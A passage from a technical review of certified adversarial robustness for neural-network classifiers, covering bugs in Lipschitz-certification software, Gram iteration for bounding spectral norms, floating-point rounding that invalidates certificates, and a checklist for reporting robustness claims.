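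The second flaw appeared when classes tied for the highest logit. The software should have ignored only the predicted class when calculating the logit for "not certified", but it ignored all the tied classes. An input whose logits are all equal therefore received a certificate for any radius, although it lies exactly on a decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can find such inputs by gradient descent. The third flaw was that weights close to 10⁻³⁸ made the computed Lipschitz constant exactly zero, so the software certified everything.

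### Bounding a norm from above

Power iteration is a poor basis for certificates even without programming errors, because its estimates are too low. In the earlier 2×2 example, the first estimate was 2.3% below the true norm. If the estimates for ten layers were all this low, the computed certified radius would be 26% too large. If the starting vector is at right angles to the leading singular direction, power iteration may never reach the true norm.

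Tobler and colleagues replaced it with Gram iteration, which Delattre and others introduced in 2023. Starting from M₀ = M, it computes

Mᵢ₊₁ = MᵢᵀMᵢ.

Each step squares all the singular values. The Frobenius norm of any matrix is at least its spectral norm, so after n steps

‖M‖₂ ≤ ‖Mₙ‖_F^(1/2ⁿ).

The right-hand side approaches the spectral norm because repeated squaring makes the largest singular value dominate the sum. Here are both methods applied to the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), whose spectral norm is 1.6180.

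| Rounds | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.7321 |
| 1 | 1.5811 | 1.6266 |
| 2 | 1.6172 | 1.6181 |

Gram iteration's upper bound on a matrix's spectral norm is loosest when all the singular values are equal. Even then, 12 rounds bring the bound to within 0.08% of the true norm for a 512×512 matrix. Stopping earlier gives smaller certified radii but never false certificates.

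Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier in Dafny, a language whose compiler checks a proof that the program meets its specification. The program calculates with exact fractions, so rounding cannot affect its result. On honestly trained networks, its certified accuracy was at most 0.22 percentage points lower than the original software's, which suggests that the original's flaws had little effect on such results.

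The method was slow because it used exact fractions. Calculating the norms took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network. The method handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, and the CIFAR-10 network classified just 57.7% of unaltered images correctly.

### Certificates and rounding errors

The Dafny proof covers a network that calculates with real numbers, but deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits. Rounding can make a computed logit jump by a small fixed amount however close two inputs are, so a deployed network has no finite Lipschitz constant. Murray investigated whether certificates are conservative enough to hold despite these rounding errors.

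Certificates from the verified program can fail when a network runs in floating-point arithmetic, though in ordinary networks the failures are tiny. Murray found pairs of inputs that contradict a certificate for the MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks from the 2025 paper. The inputs in each pair were between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ apart in float32, the usual 32-bit format, and between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³ apart in float16, which keeps fewer digits. A search starting from real test images found no failures in float32 at the normal certified radii.

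An attacker who controls the weights can make the failures matter. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network, then cancelled it with an opposite bias in the output layer. With exact arithmetic, the network behaves almost as before, and its Lipschitz bounds do not change. But float32 numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so a signal of 3.14159 added to one million becomes 3.125 once the million is subtracted. These rounding errors build up when the output layer adds its many terms.

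The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the verified program certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of the certified images, Murray found another image within that radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of the certified CIFAR-10 images. The search may have missed other false certificates.

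Murray's repair subtracts the possible rounding error from the output margin. For each rival class, it requires

output margin − L · ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0,

where L bounds the slope of the difference between the two logits. E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at the image itself, and E₂ bounds it at any other input in the ball. Both are necessary because the Lipschitz bound applies only to exact arithmetic. The proof moves from the computed margin at the image to the exact one, then to the exact margin at the altered input, and finally to the computed margin there.

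To find E₁ and E₂, the method follows the error through the network. At each layer, the error is at most

α · (error from the previous layer) + β,

where α is slightly more than the layer's spectral norm and β covers the new rounding errors in that layer. The method also checks that no number can grow too large for the format.

The table shows how much the repair lowers certified accuracy when the networks run in float32. For the last column, the certifier also runs each network in float64, a more precise format, and uses measurements from that run to tighten the error bounds. EMNIST consists of handwritten characters, and HIGGS consists of measurements from simulated particle collisions.

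| Network | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |
| HIGGS | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The loss is small except on CIFAR-10. The network's design is not the cause, because the 62-class EMNIST network has the same design. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers passing through the network, whereas L · ε depends on the radius. The error calculation starts from the length of the image vector plus the radius. This sum is about 207 times the radius for CIFAR-10 and 35 times the radius for EMNIST.

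GPUPoly lost much more certified accuracy on some networks. When Murray included most of the float32 rounding in the analysis, GPUPoly's certified accuracy fell from 41.3% to 3.0% on CIFAR-10, but by less than half a percentage point on MNIST.

Murray's certifier rejected every false certificate found in the earlier searches and certified nothing at the normal radii for the networks with altered biases. It runs Gram iteration in float64 while tracking the rounding error, which cut the calculation of the CIFAR-10 norms from tens of hours to 19.5 seconds. A proof assistant has checked the theory behind the certifier, but the certifier itself is an unverified Python program. The Dafny program's code is verified, but it ignores rounding in the network.

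In float16, neither Murray's certifier nor GPUPoly could certify anything. Large networks often run in low-precision formats like this. Hu and colleagues, for example, trained LipNeXt in bfloat16, which is even less precise. Murray's error bounds are useless once the number of inputs to a layer times the format's relative rounding error reaches 1, which happens at 256 inputs in bfloat16.

### What a robustness claim should report

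A credible claim should include at least the following:

- **Scope:** the dataset, norm and budget, and the kinds of change that the test or guarantee leaves out.
- **Ordinary accuracy:** the model's accuracy on unaltered inputs, next to that of a comparable model without the defence, which Bunzel found that papers rarely give.
- **Both bounds:** certified accuracy, if there is a certificate, and attacked accuracy for the same model at the same radii.
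- **Attacks:** a varied set that includes attacks adapted to the defence, with evidence that they converged. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) traces these requirements to a 2019 checklist by Carlini and others.
- **Certificates:** how the software bounds the Lipschitz constant from above, and whether the guarantee covers the number format in which the model runs. For randomised smoothing, the claim should also give the noise level, the number of samples and the failure probability.
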